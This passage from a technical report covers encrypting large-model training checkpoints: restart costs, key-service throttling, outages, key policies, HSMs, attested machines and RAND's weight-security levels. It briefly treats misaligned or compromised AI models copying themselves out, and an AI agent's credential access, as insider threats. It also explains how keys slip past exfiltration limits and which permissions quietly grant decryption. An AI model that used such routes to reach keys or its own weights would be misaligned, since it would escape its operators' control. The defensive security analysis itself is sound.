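| Unwrap them | Under 2 s, or about 9 s with a custom key store | Yes |
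| Read the shards | 14 to 224 s | No |
| Verify and decrypt them | 2.7 to 21.9 s, less if it overlaps with reading | Yes |
| Load the data into the accelerators | Under a second at 25 GB/s per GPU | No |
| Run the first training step | Up to several minutes | No |

Fetching and unwrapping keys doesn't require the GPUs, so a job can do both while NCCL connects them. Connecting 16,000 GPUs takes 17 seconds, so even nine seconds of key requests would fit within that time.

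### Sixteen copies of the model

Only one of the running example's 16 data-parallel copies writes the checkpoint, but all 16 need it at a restart. If each copy reads the whole checkpoint, storage must deliver 224 TB, which takes 224 seconds at 1 TB/s. If one copy reads it and passes it to the others over the training network, reading from storage takes 14 seconds.

In the third option, each copy reads a different sixteenth of the checkpoint, and the copies then exchange pieces. *FlashBoot* (2026) describes this method for starting several copies of a finished model. Each machine reads its share from its own drive, then collects the rest from the others at about 740 GB/s.

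| Who reads the checkpoint | Time to read at 1 TB/s | Decrypted per reading node | Time on one core | Time on eight cores | Unwrap calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every copy reads all of it | 224 s | 109 GB | 21.9 s | 2.7 s | 16,384 |
| One copy reads it and passes it on | 14 s | 109 GB | 21.9 s | 2.7 s | 1,024 |
| Each copy reads a sixteenth | 14 s | 6.8 GB | 1.4 s | 0.2 s | 16,384 |

The decryption times assume 5 GB/s per core and no overlap with reading. If a node decrypts each chunk while the next one arrives, keeping pace with the reads takes a tenth of a core in the first and third cases and 1.6 cores in the second. The reading times leave out the exchange between copies. The exchange could be short, since a node with eight 400 Gb/s links can in principle receive 109 GB in 0.3 seconds.

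In practice passing the data on takes longer, but it still pays off with more than a few copies. Gaffney, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Orbax*, tested it with a 70-billion-parameter model, Google's cloud storage and 64 machines per copy:

| Copies of the model | Every copy reads from storage | One copy reads and passes the data on |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 27.9 s | 35.3 s |
| 4 | 51.8 s | 33.3 s |
| 16 | 156.0 s | 38.5 s |
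| 32 | 231.1 s | 46.9 s |

These machines had no accelerators and slower network links than real training nodes, so Gaffney and colleagues expect a larger gain on actual hardware.

When one copy of the model reads an encrypted checkpoint and passes the data to the others, only that copy has to contact the key service, which is a further benefit. The reading nodes can send plaintext over the training network, which carries the model's gradients anyway. On a network shared with other users, they should instead send the ciphertext and deliver the data keys over an encrypted connection. Each node then decrypts the data itself.

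Real restarts often read data far more slowly than the storage system allows. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) analyses the training of a 102-billion-parameter model on 60 nodes with eight GPUs each. Loading the checkpoint and training data took 33 minutes on average, at 150.8 GB/s, or 21.5% of the storage's maximum. That is about 2.5 GB/s per node, so half a CPU core per node could have decrypted the data as it arrived. Reading slowed towards the end of all 20 restarts measured, probably because only a few processes still had work left. A single node with a slow cipher or a delayed key would hold up the whole job in the same way.

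### When 16,384 processes ask for keys at once

If all 16,384 processes request a key in the same second, they exceed the smallest AWS KMS quota, which is 10,000 requests per second. AWS KMS then rejects the surplus requests with a ThrottlingException error. AWS recommends that programs wait before retrying, and some of its software libraries do this automatically.

At 10,000 calls per second, the processes need at least 1.6 seconds to get their keys. With a custom key store, which accepts 1,800 calls per second, they need 9.1 seconds, and careless retries can stop the job. If every rejected process waits exactly one second and gives up after five attempts, only 9,000 processes get a key and the other 7,384 exit. Waits should get longer with each attempt and include a random part, so that the rejected processes don't all retry at the same time.

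Staggering the first requests avoids most rejections. If each process divides its own number by 1,500 and waits that many seconds, the requests arrive at 1,500 per second and the last one goes out after 11 seconds. This leaves some of the quota for other programs that use the same key store.

Where small tensors are stored can multiply the number of unwrap calls. Some tensors are identical on every process, and a saving program may spread them across many files to share the work of writing them. *Cosmos 3* (2026), a report on models for robots and other physical systems, found that this made every process read every file when loading. With a separate key for each of 1,024 shards, the running example would then make 16.8 million unwrap calls, taking 28 minutes at 10,000 per second. The Cosmos developers put all the shared tensors in the first process's file, so each process reads only that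 file and its own. The same fix would cut the example to about 33,000 calls. Deriving the shard keys from one checkpoint key would also reduce the calls, because each process would then unwrap only one key.

A job that keeps failing repeats all these calls at each restart. In Lablup's cluster, 12 series of automatic restarts included 73 attempts in total, or about six per series, typically 11 minutes apart. At that spacing the calls wouldn't strain a quota, but six attempts at the running example's size would add about 98,000 entries to the audit log, which would make a thief's requests harder to spot.

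### CryptoTensors load times

Zhu and colleagues also timed loading in their encrypted file format, CryptoTensors. In NumPy, a Python library for numerical arrays, the largest model, with 32 billion parameters, took 41.4 seconds to load from an unencrypted file and 95.0 seconds from an encrypted one. In PyTorch, the time rose from 1.57 seconds to 95.3 seconds, an increase of nearly 6,000%.

The percentage is large mostly because the ordinary PyTorch load was so fast. It read 65 GB in 1.57 seconds, or 41 GB/s, which is more than a hundred times what the test's hard disk could deliver, so the file must already have been in Linux's page cache. As Andersen and colleagues note, a program can map a Safetensors file into memory and use the data without copying it. PyTorch did this, while NumPy made its own copy of each tensor and took 26 times as long.

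A program can't use an encrypted file this way, because the cached pages contain ciphertext. CryptoTensors makes further copies as well. For one tensor of about 300 MiB in PyTorch, the time divides as follows:

| Operation | Time | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the encrypted data | 0.185 s | 45% |
| Decrypt it | 0.055 s | 14% |
| Copy the result into a Python object | 0.168 s | 41% |

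Decryption ran at 5.6 GB/s, so decrypting the whole model takes about 12 seconds. Even an infinitely fast cipher would leave more than 80 of the 95 seconds. The copies also tripled peak memory use in PyTorch.

At the same overall speed of 0.68 GB/s, a process in the running example would take 20 seconds to load its 13.7 GB shard. A better loader would read ciphertext into a small reusable buffer and decrypt it directly into the memory the accelerator reads from. With Lustre's client-side encryption, programs can still memory-map the file because the page cache holds plaintext.

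Slow loading also affects programs that only run the model, such as those that test each new checkpoint. In vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, the 32-billion-parameter model took 112 seconds to load with encryption and 7.6 seconds without it. Once loaded, the model generated text equally fast in both cases.

### Resuming on a different number of nodes

A run sometimes has to resume with fewer nodes or with the model divided differently, so the new processes need parts of several old shards. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) describes a common solution, in which the checkpoint records each tensor's full shape and the position of every saved piece within it. A new process can then work out which pieces overlap with the part it needs.

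Gaffney and colleagues give an example of how this causes unnecessary reads. Suppose 64 devices hold a matrix as a grid of 16 rows by 4 columns of blocks, and the new run divides it into 64 horizontal strips. Each strip crosses four old blocks but needs only a quarter of each, so a loader that can only read whole blocks fetches four times as much data as it uses. If the checkpoint stores every block as four horizontal pieces, each strip consists of exactly four pieces, and the loader reads only the data it needs.

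In tests, loading a 70-billion-parameter checkpoint saved from 128 devices onto 128 devices with a different division took 45.2 seconds from whole blocks and 13.4 seconds from pieces of up to about 32 MiB. Loading it onto 32 devices took 34.4 seconds from whole blocks and 14.4 seconds from the smaller pieces.

A process can't verify part of an AES-GCM message, so if each shard is encrypted as a single message, the process has to fetch and decrypt the whole shard even when it needs only part of it. In the running example, a process that needs a quarter of each of four shards would decrypt 54.7 GB instead of 13.7 GB, which takes 11 seconds on one core instead of 2.7. If each shard is encrypted in separate 64 MiB chunks, the process reads little more than it needs, as long as the part it needs is contiguous in the file.

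That condition often fails because a vertical slice of a matrix takes a few bytes from every row, so it can touch every chunk even if the chunks are small. A checkpoint writer should therefore cut each tensor into rectangular blocks, then encrypt each block as one chunk. CryptoTensors uses one tag per tensor, so a program that needs only a slice must still decrypt the entire tensor to verify it.

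The new processes also need more keys. If each of 16,384 processes reads from four old shards, together they make 65,536 unwrap calls, which take 6.6 seconds at 10,000 calls per second. The processes must also build the associated data from the old shard and chunk numbers. They read these numbers from the checkpoint's index, so the index needs authentication too.

### How much training time a slower restart costs

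Saving more often takes more time but loses less work when a failure comes. The Young/Daly rule, the standard way to choose the interval, uses three times: the stall δ that each save causes, the mean time between failures M and the restart time R. With saves T seconds apart, the lost time as a fraction of useful training time is

loss = δ/T + T/(2M) + R/M

The first term is the time spent on saves. The second is work that the run has to repeat, since a failure comes halfway between two saves on average. The third is the restarts themselves. Zhang and colleagues derive the interval with the smallest loss by setting the derivative with respect to T to zero:

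best T = √(2δM)

smallest loss = √(2δ/M) + R/M

For a failure every three hours (10,800 seconds), this gives:

| Stall | Restart time | Best interval | Lost to saves and repeated work | Lost to restarts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 s | 300 s | 465 s | 4.3% | 2.8% |
| 11 s | 300 s | 487 s | 4.5% | 2.8% |
| 10 s | 330 s | 465 s | 4.3% | 3.1% |

If encryption made the stall 10% longer, the run would lose another 0.2% of its time. With asynchronous saving, the stall doesn't have to grow. If restarts took 30 seconds longer, the run would lose 0.3% of its time, and a well-built loader adds much less than 30 seconds. Even decrypting a whole node's data on one core, without overlap, would lose 0.2%.

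The interval between saves matters little near the best value. Lablup estimated that during one phase of its run, saving every 81.5 minutes instead of the ideal 58.1 raised lost time only from 1.72% to 1.82%. A team that adds encryption can therefore usually keep its old schedule. The rule assumes that failures are random, but Lablup found that they aren't entirely, partly because operators tend to stop a job just after a save.

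Three hours is a reasonable assumption for a run of this size. The table scales some published failure rates to the running example's 16,384 GPUs, assuming failures grow in proportion to the number of GPUs.

| Training run | Time between failures | Scaled to 16,384 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| 60 nodes with 480 GPUs (Lablup) | 56.2 hours | 1.6 hours |
| Llama 3 405B on 16,384 GPUs | 3.1 hours | 3.1 hours |
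| Meta, about 32,000 GPUs (Salpekar and colleagues) | 2.6 hours | 5.1 hours |
| Meta, about 100,000 GPUs (Salpekar and colleagues) | 18 minutes | 1.8 hours |

The Llama 3 figure comes from the 419 unexpected failures in 54 days that *MoFa* (2025) cites. The 32,000-GPU figure assumes eight GPUs per server because Salpekar and colleagues give the rate per server, at 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day.

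Restart time matters much more in the largest runs. At 100,000 GPUs, Meta had a failure every 18 minutes and took about 10 minutes to restart, which left 44% of the time for training. Another 30 seconds per restart would reduce that to 42%.

Meta avoids restarting the whole job when a GPU fails. Only the copy of the model that contains that GPU goes offline, and the other copies keep training. The recovering copy fetches the current weights and optimizer state from a healthy copy's host memory. Salpekar and colleagues report that this cut the stall from 10 minutes to 3 and raised the share of useful time to 80%. The job still writes a checkpoint to storage every 100 steps but reads it only after a complete shutdown, so encrypting those checkpoints would add no time to most recoveries. But the state sent between nodes needs its own protection if anyone else can listen on that network.

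### When the key service is unreachable

A job that already has its data keys can keep running through an outage of the key service, but if it fails, it can't restart until the service returns. Cloud outages can last much longer than a restart. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes problems in its Northern Virginia region in October 2025 that began with a database service and lasted 14.5 hours. If a key service were down for that long, a job that fails every three hours on average would have a 99% chance of failing at least once during the outage. It would be idle for an average of 11.5 hours, nearly 1% of a 54-day run.

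Copies inside the cluster help with most failures. A job can keep its latest state in the memory of neighbouring machines, or recover from a healthy copy as Meta does, and neither method requires the key service. If the whole cluster loses power, those copies are lost. An encrypted copy on the nodes' own drives would survive, but the job can use it only if the data keys are still available.

A small service on each node could hold the unwrapped keys in memory, so a crashed job can restart without new calls to unwrap them. This leaves the keys exposed for longer to anyone who breaks into the node. It also doesn't help a replacement node, unless that node can get the keys from another one.

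For longer outages, a team needs both the checkpoint and a usable wrapping key in a second region. According to Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026), a third-party copy of AWS's status notices, AWS told customers of its United Arab Emirates region in March 2026 to recover from backups in other regions. The incident stayed open for 50 days. A backup elsewhere would have been useless if its data keys could be unwrapped only in the damaged region. A team can use AWS KMS multi-Region keys, which have working replicas in other regions, or wrap every data key twice, under keys in two regions. Wrapping twice adds 171 kB to the running example's checkpoint.

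The program that launches the job should try to unwrap one data key before it starts thousands of processes. Without this check, if the keys can't be unwrapped, a job that restarts automatically every 11 minutes would fail 79 times in 14.5 hours, and operators might blame the nodes.

### When someone deletes the key

Deleting the wrapping key is worse than an outage because the checkpoints are lost once the deletion waiting period ends. A job that requests new data keys for every save will get an error at its next save, but one that reuses cached data keys won't get one until it restarts. Large runs fail every few hours, so their operators would normally discover the problem in time to cancel the deletion.

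Archived checkpoints are at greater risk because nobody may load them for months, and the key's deletion waiting period can pass before anyone notices. AWS warns that a new symmetric KMS key can't decrypt the old data, even if it contains the same key material, because AWS KMS ties each ciphertext to the original key. Keys can also become unusable without being deleted, for example if the customer closes the AWS account or if imported key material expires. The customer can import expired material again if someone has kept a copy.

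Regular restore drills catch these problems while there is still time to fix them. A drill should use the same permissions as a real restart and avoid any keys left in memory. It can go as follows:

1. Pick a checkpoint from storage and unwrap all its data keys.
2. Read every chunk and verify its tag.
3. Load the model on a different number of nodes and run a training step.
4. Compare the training loss with the value in the original run's log.

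The first two steps need no accelerators. A single node reading at 7.8 GB/s can verify all 14 TB in half an hour with two cores. Unwrapping the 1,024 keys takes seconds, so a team can do that every day for each checkpoint it wants to keep. It should at least do so at intervals shorter than the waiting period for deletion, which can be as short as a week.

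## Who can decrypt the checkpoints

Client-side encryption, which encrypts checkpoints on the training nodes, prevents the people who run the storage from reading them. Security then depends on the nodes, which still handle plaintext, and on the key policy, because anyone it allows to unwrap the data keys can read a checkpoint without access to a node.

The table shows who can read a checkpoint under five methods, assuming that the training nodes are ordinary cloud machines and that each person or program has only the access named in the first column. For Lustre, AWS KMS wraps the secret that unlocks the checkpoint directory. In the self-held case, the team keeps its own AES wrapping key and loads it onto the nodes.

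| Who | Lustre with fscrypt | S3 client-side encryption, AWS KMS key | S3 client-side encryption, self-held key | SSE-C | SSE-KMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storage administrator | No | No | No | Not without the key | Not without permission to use the KMS key |
| Thief with a disk or a raw copy of the bucket | No | No | No | No | No |
| Cloud provider staff | In principle, through the nodes or KMS | In principle, through the nodes or KMS | In principle, through the nodes | In principle, through the nodes or while S3 handles a request | In principle, through the nodes, S3 or KMS |
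| Root user on a training node | Everything in the unlocked directory | The node's own new shards, plus whatever its role can unwrap | Everything the node can download | Everything the node can download and has keys for | Everything the node's role can read |
| Holder of the job's credentials | Yes, from a machine that can mount Lustre | Only if the role can unwrap keys | Not without the key | Not without the key | Only if the role can read the objects |
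| Key administrator | By changing the key policy | By changing the key policy | Yes | Yes | By changing the key policy |
| Backup and inference teams | Both, because both need the master key | Backup no; inference if permitted | Backup no; inference if given the key | Backup no, using replication; inference if given the key | Backup no, using replication; inference if permitted |
| Court order served on the provider | In principle, through KMS | In principle, through KMS | Ciphertext only | Ciphertext only, unless the provider captures a later key | In principle |
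| AI agent with cluster credentials | Everything it may read in unlocked directories | Whatever its role can unwrap | Whatever it can download, if it can reach the key | Whatever it can download, if it can reach the keys | Whatever its role can read |

### Storage staff, thieves and the provider

According to Buisson, an attacker who can read a Lustre server's memory still can't read the files, because the servers never receive a key. S3 likewise takes no part in decrypting client-encrypted objects and treats them as ordinary data, according to AWS's *Protecting data by using client-side encryption*. An administrator with every S3 permission therefore gets only ciphertext.

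With SSE-KMS, the administrator also needs permission to use the KMS key. The requirement adds no protection if the bucket uses the account's default key for S3, because that key's fixed policy lets anyone in the account who can read the object in S3 decrypt it.

Under all five methods, a thief cannot read the checkpoints on a stolen disk. According to the Linux kernel documentation, fscrypt guarantees this only against a thief who copies the storage once. If an intruder alters the files while the system is offline and an authorised user opens them later, fscrypt guarantees neither secrecy nor authenticity. On Lustre, such tampering would require access to the servers' drives while the file system is down.

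The provider's staff have more routes to the plaintext. With server-side encryption, S3 has the plaintext in memory during each upload and download. With client-side encryption and AWS KMS, the provider stores the ciphertext in one service and the wrapping key in another. Staff can't copy the wrapping key out of its hardware, but KMS unwraps data keys for any request it accepts as authorised. AWS Support can restore access to a key whose policy has locked everyone out. Because the provider runs the host machines, someone who controlled a host could in principle read a training node's memory, however the checkpoints are encrypted.

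Those routes also determine what a provider could hand over under a court order. If the team holds the wrapping key itself, the provider has only ciphertext. With SSE-C, the provider has ciphertext and a salted hash of the key, though it could capture the key the next time the job sends it. Whether a court could make a provider unwrap a customer's keys depends on the country's law. The only technical way to prevent this is to hold the key outside the provider, and the customer may then receive a court order of its own.

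### On the training nodes

Once someone has loaded the key, only ordinary file permissions keep other users of a node out of the files. According to the Linux kernel documentation, extra access rules for encrypted files would just repeat those permissions, because only the kernel's own checks protect the data at that point.

A root user can bypass those permissions and copy any data encrypted with a key that is in use. An attacker who can only read kernel memory, for instance through a software flaw, can steal the keys themselves. The keys may also remain in memory for a short time after the power goes off.

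On Lustre, one compromised node is enough to expose all of the run's checkpoints, because every node that writes to the directory holds the master key. fscrypt cannot let a node write new checkpoints without also letting it read old ones. The job's credentials give the same access, because the job must unwrap the master key to start.

With the S3 methods, a team can let a job write checkpoints without letting it read them back. With client-side encryption and AWS KMS, the job can have permission to create data keys but not to decrypt old ones. With a self-held AES key or SSE-C, the team can withhold permission to download the checkpoints. The team also has to do this with SSE-KMS, because a 13.7 GB shard must be uploaded in parts, and S3 requires permission to decrypt as well as to create data keys for a multipart upload.

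Newer versions of fscrypt can use hardware-wrapped keys, which the processor's encryption hardware unwraps without revealing them to Linux. A root user can still read files while the machine is running, but can't steal a key that works after the machine is switched off. This would help against an intruder with little time or bandwidth to copy the files. However, hardware-wrapped keys require inline encryption hardware, which Lustre doesn't support.

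Limiting how fast data can leave the cluster is a common defence against weight theft, but keys are small enough to get out quickly despite the limit. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) gives 400 KB per hour as an example. At that rate, copying out the running example's model would take more than 140 years, even at 4 bits per parameter (500 GB), while copying out a checkpoint's 1,024 data keys (33 KB) would take five minutes. A thief who can copy the ciphertext from a bucket outside the limit needs only the keys, so the encrypted checkpoints should stay behind the same limit as the plaintext.

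An AI agent that manages training jobs has the same access as a person with its credentials, but it can act faster and at any hour. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) count misaligned or compromised models that try to copy themselves out as a distinct kind of insider threat. They expect the defences against hostile states to help substantially against this threat too, and their first draft contains no measures aimed specifically at misaligned AI. For checkpoints, the obvious precaution is to let an agent that restarts jobs request a restart from the launcher, without giving it the role that unwraps keys.

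### A sample key policy

AWS KMS attaches a key policy to each wrapping key, which lists who may make which calls. A policy for one run, r17, could divide the work among five roles:

| Role | Who uses it | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Save | The running job | Create data keys for r17 |
| Restart | The job launcher, briefly at each start | Unwrap data keys for r17 |
| Key administrator | Security staff | Disable or enable the key, schedule or cancel its deletion |
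| Policy editor | An approval service, after two people agree | Change the key policy |
| Export | An approval service, after a second person agrees | Rewrap data keys under a recipient's key |

The statement for the first role would be:

```
{"Sid": "Save",
 "Effect": "Allow",
 "Principal": {"AWS": "arn:aws:iam::111122223333:role/r17-save"},
 "Action": "kms:GenerateDataKey",
 "Resource": "*",
 "Condition": {"StringEquals": {"kms:EncryptionContext:run": "r17"}}}
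```

The restart statement differs only in its name, its role and its action, which is `kms:Decrypt`. At a restart, the launcher unwraps the keys, passes them to the processes and gives up the role. For the rest of the run, an intruder with root access to one writing node can get the keys to that node's eight new shards, or 109 GB of the 14 TB checkpoint. To decrypt a complete checkpoint, the intruder would need root access to all 128 writing nodes. If the save role could also call Decrypt, one node would be enough, as it is on Lustre.

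Key administrators and policy editors need separate roles because anyone who can change the policy can give themselves permission to decrypt. The separation also keeps a single administrator from reading checkpoints by accident or under pressure.

KMS checks each request against one caller's permissions and can't require a second person's approval. A separate service has to enforce that rule by holding the export role and using it only after someone other than the requester has agreed. The service never needs the unencrypted data keys, since KMS can re-encrypt them internally. But an intruder who takes over the service can export any checkpoint, so the service needs as much protection as the KMS key.

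### Permissions that undo the policy

The default policy for a KMS key created through the programming interface can undo these protections. It gives the whole account permission for every KMS action, so the account's general access rules also apply to the key. Anyone with a general administrator role can then decrypt every checkpoint, and anyone who can edit access rules can grant themselves the same right. A team can remove this permission, but if it then loses the role that can edit the key's policy, it has to ask AWS Support for help.

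Other permissions have the same effect less visibly:

- `kms:ReEncrypt*` lets someone rewrap the data keys under a key in their own account and unwrap them there. AWS's standard set of permissions for key users includes it.
- `kms:CreateGrant` lets someone pass the right to decrypt to another role.
- Permission to start a job under the restart role lets a researcher run a program that unwraps the keys and prints them.

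Searching the policy only for `kms:Decrypt` would miss all three. Trying to open an old checkpoint from each role, including the general administrator's, is a safer test.

### Why an unattended restart needs standing permission

A run of the example's size fails about every three hours, and requiring a person to approve each restart would leave thousands of GPUs idle at night. The launcher therefore needs permission to use the restart role at any time, and an intruder who takes over the launcher gains the same permission.

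The team can limit what this permission exposes. When a new checkpoint is complete, an automatic task can rewrap the data keys of older checkpoints under an archive key that the restart role can't use. The task must also delete the old wrapped keys, including any versions S3 has kept, because the restart role could still unwrap them. An alarm can compare the key service's log with the scheduler's record of restarts and report any unwrapping without a matching restart.

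None of this protects the latest checkpoint, which is usually the one a thief wants most. A person can approve exports, evaluations and the reopening of archived checkpoints because these can wait. For restarts, which can't wait, the remaining option is to make permission to decrypt depend on the machine as well as the credentials.

### Hardware security modules and external key stores

A hardware security module (HSM) is a tamper-resistant device that uses keys internally and doesn't release them. AWS KMS keeps its wrapping keys in HSMs that AWS runs. Neither AWS staff nor the customer's staff can copy a wrapping key, but anyone with permission can still have the HSM use it to unwrap a data key.

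With an external key store, the customer runs the HSM. AWS (2022) introduced the option for customers whose rules require keys to stay outside AWS and under their sole control, and developed it with suppliers such as Thales, Entrust and Fortanix. According to AWS, to encrypt or decrypt a data key, KMS sends a request to a proxy, a program that the customer also runs. The proxy translates the request for the HSM, which is outside AWS's data centres, and returns the result to KMS.

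An external key protects stored checkpoints well against the provider. AWS can't view, manage or delete the key, so the customer can make every checkpoint unreadable by disconnecting the proxy. Even under a court order, AWS could not unwrap the data keys without the customer's cooperation. But while the job runs, KMS sends unencrypted data keys to the nodes, so it briefly handles each one. If the team uses the external key with SSE-KMS, S3 also receives the unencrypted checkpoints. The team can avoid this by using the external key for client-side encryption, which AWS also supports.

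The protection against insiders depends on who runs the proxy. If a separate team runs it, with its own access rules and log, a cloud administrator who rewrites the key policy still can't decrypt anything the proxy refuses. But the proxy has to accept ordinary restarts, so someone who controls the launcher can still get the keys. The proxy and the HSM also add two systems that must work before a failed job can restart.

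### Releasing keys only to approved machines

A trusted execution environment is a part of a processor whose memory the host's operating system and administrators can't read. Intel and AMD processors can protect a whole virtual machine this way, and recent NVIDIA GPUs can join it. The hardware can also prove what software it has started, which is called attestation. A key service can use that proof before it releases a data key:

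1. The protected machine starts, and the processor computes a hash of the software it loads.
2. The machine creates a temporary key pair. The processor signs a report that contains the hash and the public key, and the GPU adds a signed report of its own.
3. The key service checks both signatures against the manufacturers' certificates and compares the hash with a list of approved software.
4. If everything matches, it unwraps the data key and encrypts it with the temporary public key.
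5. The machine decrypts the data key with its private key, which has never left protected memory.

A thief who copies the launcher's credentials to another machine now gets nothing, because that machine can't produce the right report. This makes unattended restarts much safer.

The provider's host can't read the protected machine's memory either. According to *The Serialized Bridge* (2026), the host does start the protected machines, assign their GPUs and, on NVIDIA's B300 systems, manage the switches that connect the GPUs. The customer can verify the processor's report, the GPU's protected mode and the state of the connections. A hostile provider could still stop a run, but it should not be able to read the run's data.

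Protection against physical attacks is weaker. In *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe a threat model in which the attacker controls all the host's software and taps the links between chips. The links carry ciphertext, so tapping them doesn't reveal the data. But they assume everything inside the processor and GPU packages can be trusted, and they exclude side channels such as timing or power use. Thiergart and colleagues add that NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs depend on the processor's protected environment for memory isolation and code checks.

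Attestation protects much less against an insider who can change the approved software. The hash shows which program started, but an approved program can still have a debugging shell or a function that saves plaintext weights. Researchers change training code often, which makes this harder to control. If the approved image loads whatever Python script the job supplies, the hash doesn't cover the script. The team therefore needs to sign the scripts as well, require a second person to review them, and remove remote login from the image.

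### What protected training costs

The reported increase in training time has fallen from several times the normal time to little more than a tenth of it, at least within one machine. Lee and colleagues trained models on four protected GPUs, with a full copy of the model on each. Training steps took 8.68 times as long on average, and 41.6 times as long for GPT-2-XL. The GPUs exchanged gradients in many small messages, each of which needed encryption and an authentication tag. Using larger messages cut the slowdown for GPT-2-XL to 3.03 times.

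Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, tested a newer system with eight B200 GPUs, which encrypt the traffic on the links between them:

| Model and number format | Step without protection | Step with protection | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 billion parameters, 16-bit | 13.95 s | 15.8 s | 13% |
| 41 billion parameters, 8-bit | 14.5 s | 18.0 s | 24% |
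| About 43 billion parameters, mixture of experts | 2.16 s | 2.40 s | 11% |

Asad and Grunseid, who work for Confidential.ai, attribute the whole increase to encrypted traffic between the GPUs, since computation ran at full speed. The two studies used different models and divided the work differently, so the improvement isn't all due to the hardware. The 8-bit figure may also be atypical, because 8-bit training was slower than 16-bit training even without protection.

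A slowdown of 11 to 13% would add six or seven days to a 54-day run, far more than encrypting checkpoints would. The slowdown would probably be larger in the running example, which spreads each copy of the model over 128 nodes. Asad and Grunseid tested a single host and did not measure traffic between nodes. They explain that protected mode blocks direct transfers between a GPU's memory and the network card. The data has to pass through host memory, on an encrypted path that carries about 10 GB/s per GPU and doesn't get faster with more processor threads. A 400 Gb/s network link can carry five times as much. TDISP, a future standard for connecting devices to protected machines, should remove the need to go through host memory.

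Checkpoints use the same path. A 13.7 GB shard would take about 1.4 seconds to reach host memory, compared with 0.55 seconds over the 25 GB/s link assumed earlier. Writing in the background would leave ample time for the slower transfer.

### RAND's recommendations and what laboratories say they do

RAND's report is the main public guide to protecting model weights. It draws on interviews with about 30 experts, including 14 staff members of leading AI companies, and defines five security levels, from SL1 for amateur attackers to SL5 for the top-priority operations of the most capable states. Each level includes the measures of those below it. Several of them concern keys and access:

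| Level | What RAND recommends |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Encrypt weights with at least 128-bit encryption, in storage and on untrusted networks |
| SL2 | Use 256-bit encryption and keep all keys in a key management system |
| SL3 | Have several people, including a senior executive, approve each full copy; let at most 20 people make copies |
| SL4 | Use trusted execution environments that run only audited, signed code; limit output rates in hardware |
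| SL5 | Provide no way to recover a lost key; store weights on a completely isolated network |

All the methods in this section can meet the encryption rules of SL1 and SL2. The copying rule at SL3 matches the export role in the sample policy. RAND would also limit direct access on an isolated network to 50 people and rate-limited access to 100. Some of the experts thought weights could not be secure unless only a few dozen people had access, while others considered cutting access that far unnecessary or impractical.

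The higher levels need some adaptation for checkpoints. For SL4, RAND wants the trusted environment to create the weights' encryption key, never release it, and output only the model's answers. That suits a finished model, but a checkpoint has to be decrypted on another machine after the first one fails, so the key must pass to other attested machines or stay in a key service that checks them. SL5 bans key recovery, so losing the wrapping key would mean losing the training run unless the team keeps several working copies of the key in separate HSMs.

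RAND considered SL5 impossible at the time. The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues, published in March 2026, aims to make it achievable by 2028 or 2029. It would require two people to authorise critical operations on protected models, and it would move decryption into the accelerator. The accelerator would store its keys in a part of the chip that the host can't read, and would re-encrypt data before the host could access it. A root user on the training node would then see only ciphertext, but the draft says current accelerators don't meet its requirements. Security leaders from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed, but the draft says this doesn't imply their endorsement, and their involvement isn't evidence of what their companies do.

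In June 2024, OpenAI said that several people must approve access to storage accounts with sensitive model weights, and that it keeps secrets in key management services. In May 2025, when Anthropic introduced its ASL-3 protections, it said that two people must authorise access to model weights and that it limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. These are the companies' own accounts, and both may have changed their practices since. The approvals resemble RAND's SL3 measures, and would work the same way whether the training nodes or the storage service encrypted the checkpoints.

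In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker said that weights were sometimes still on researchers' own laptops, though this was becoming less common. The speaker named no company. If this is right, checkpoint encryption would not protect those copies, because someone with permission to decrypt the weights had already taken them out of the system.

Encryption also protects little of the knowledge used to build the model. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that training methods are spread across code, documents and people's memories, and that people can pass some of them on in a short conversation.
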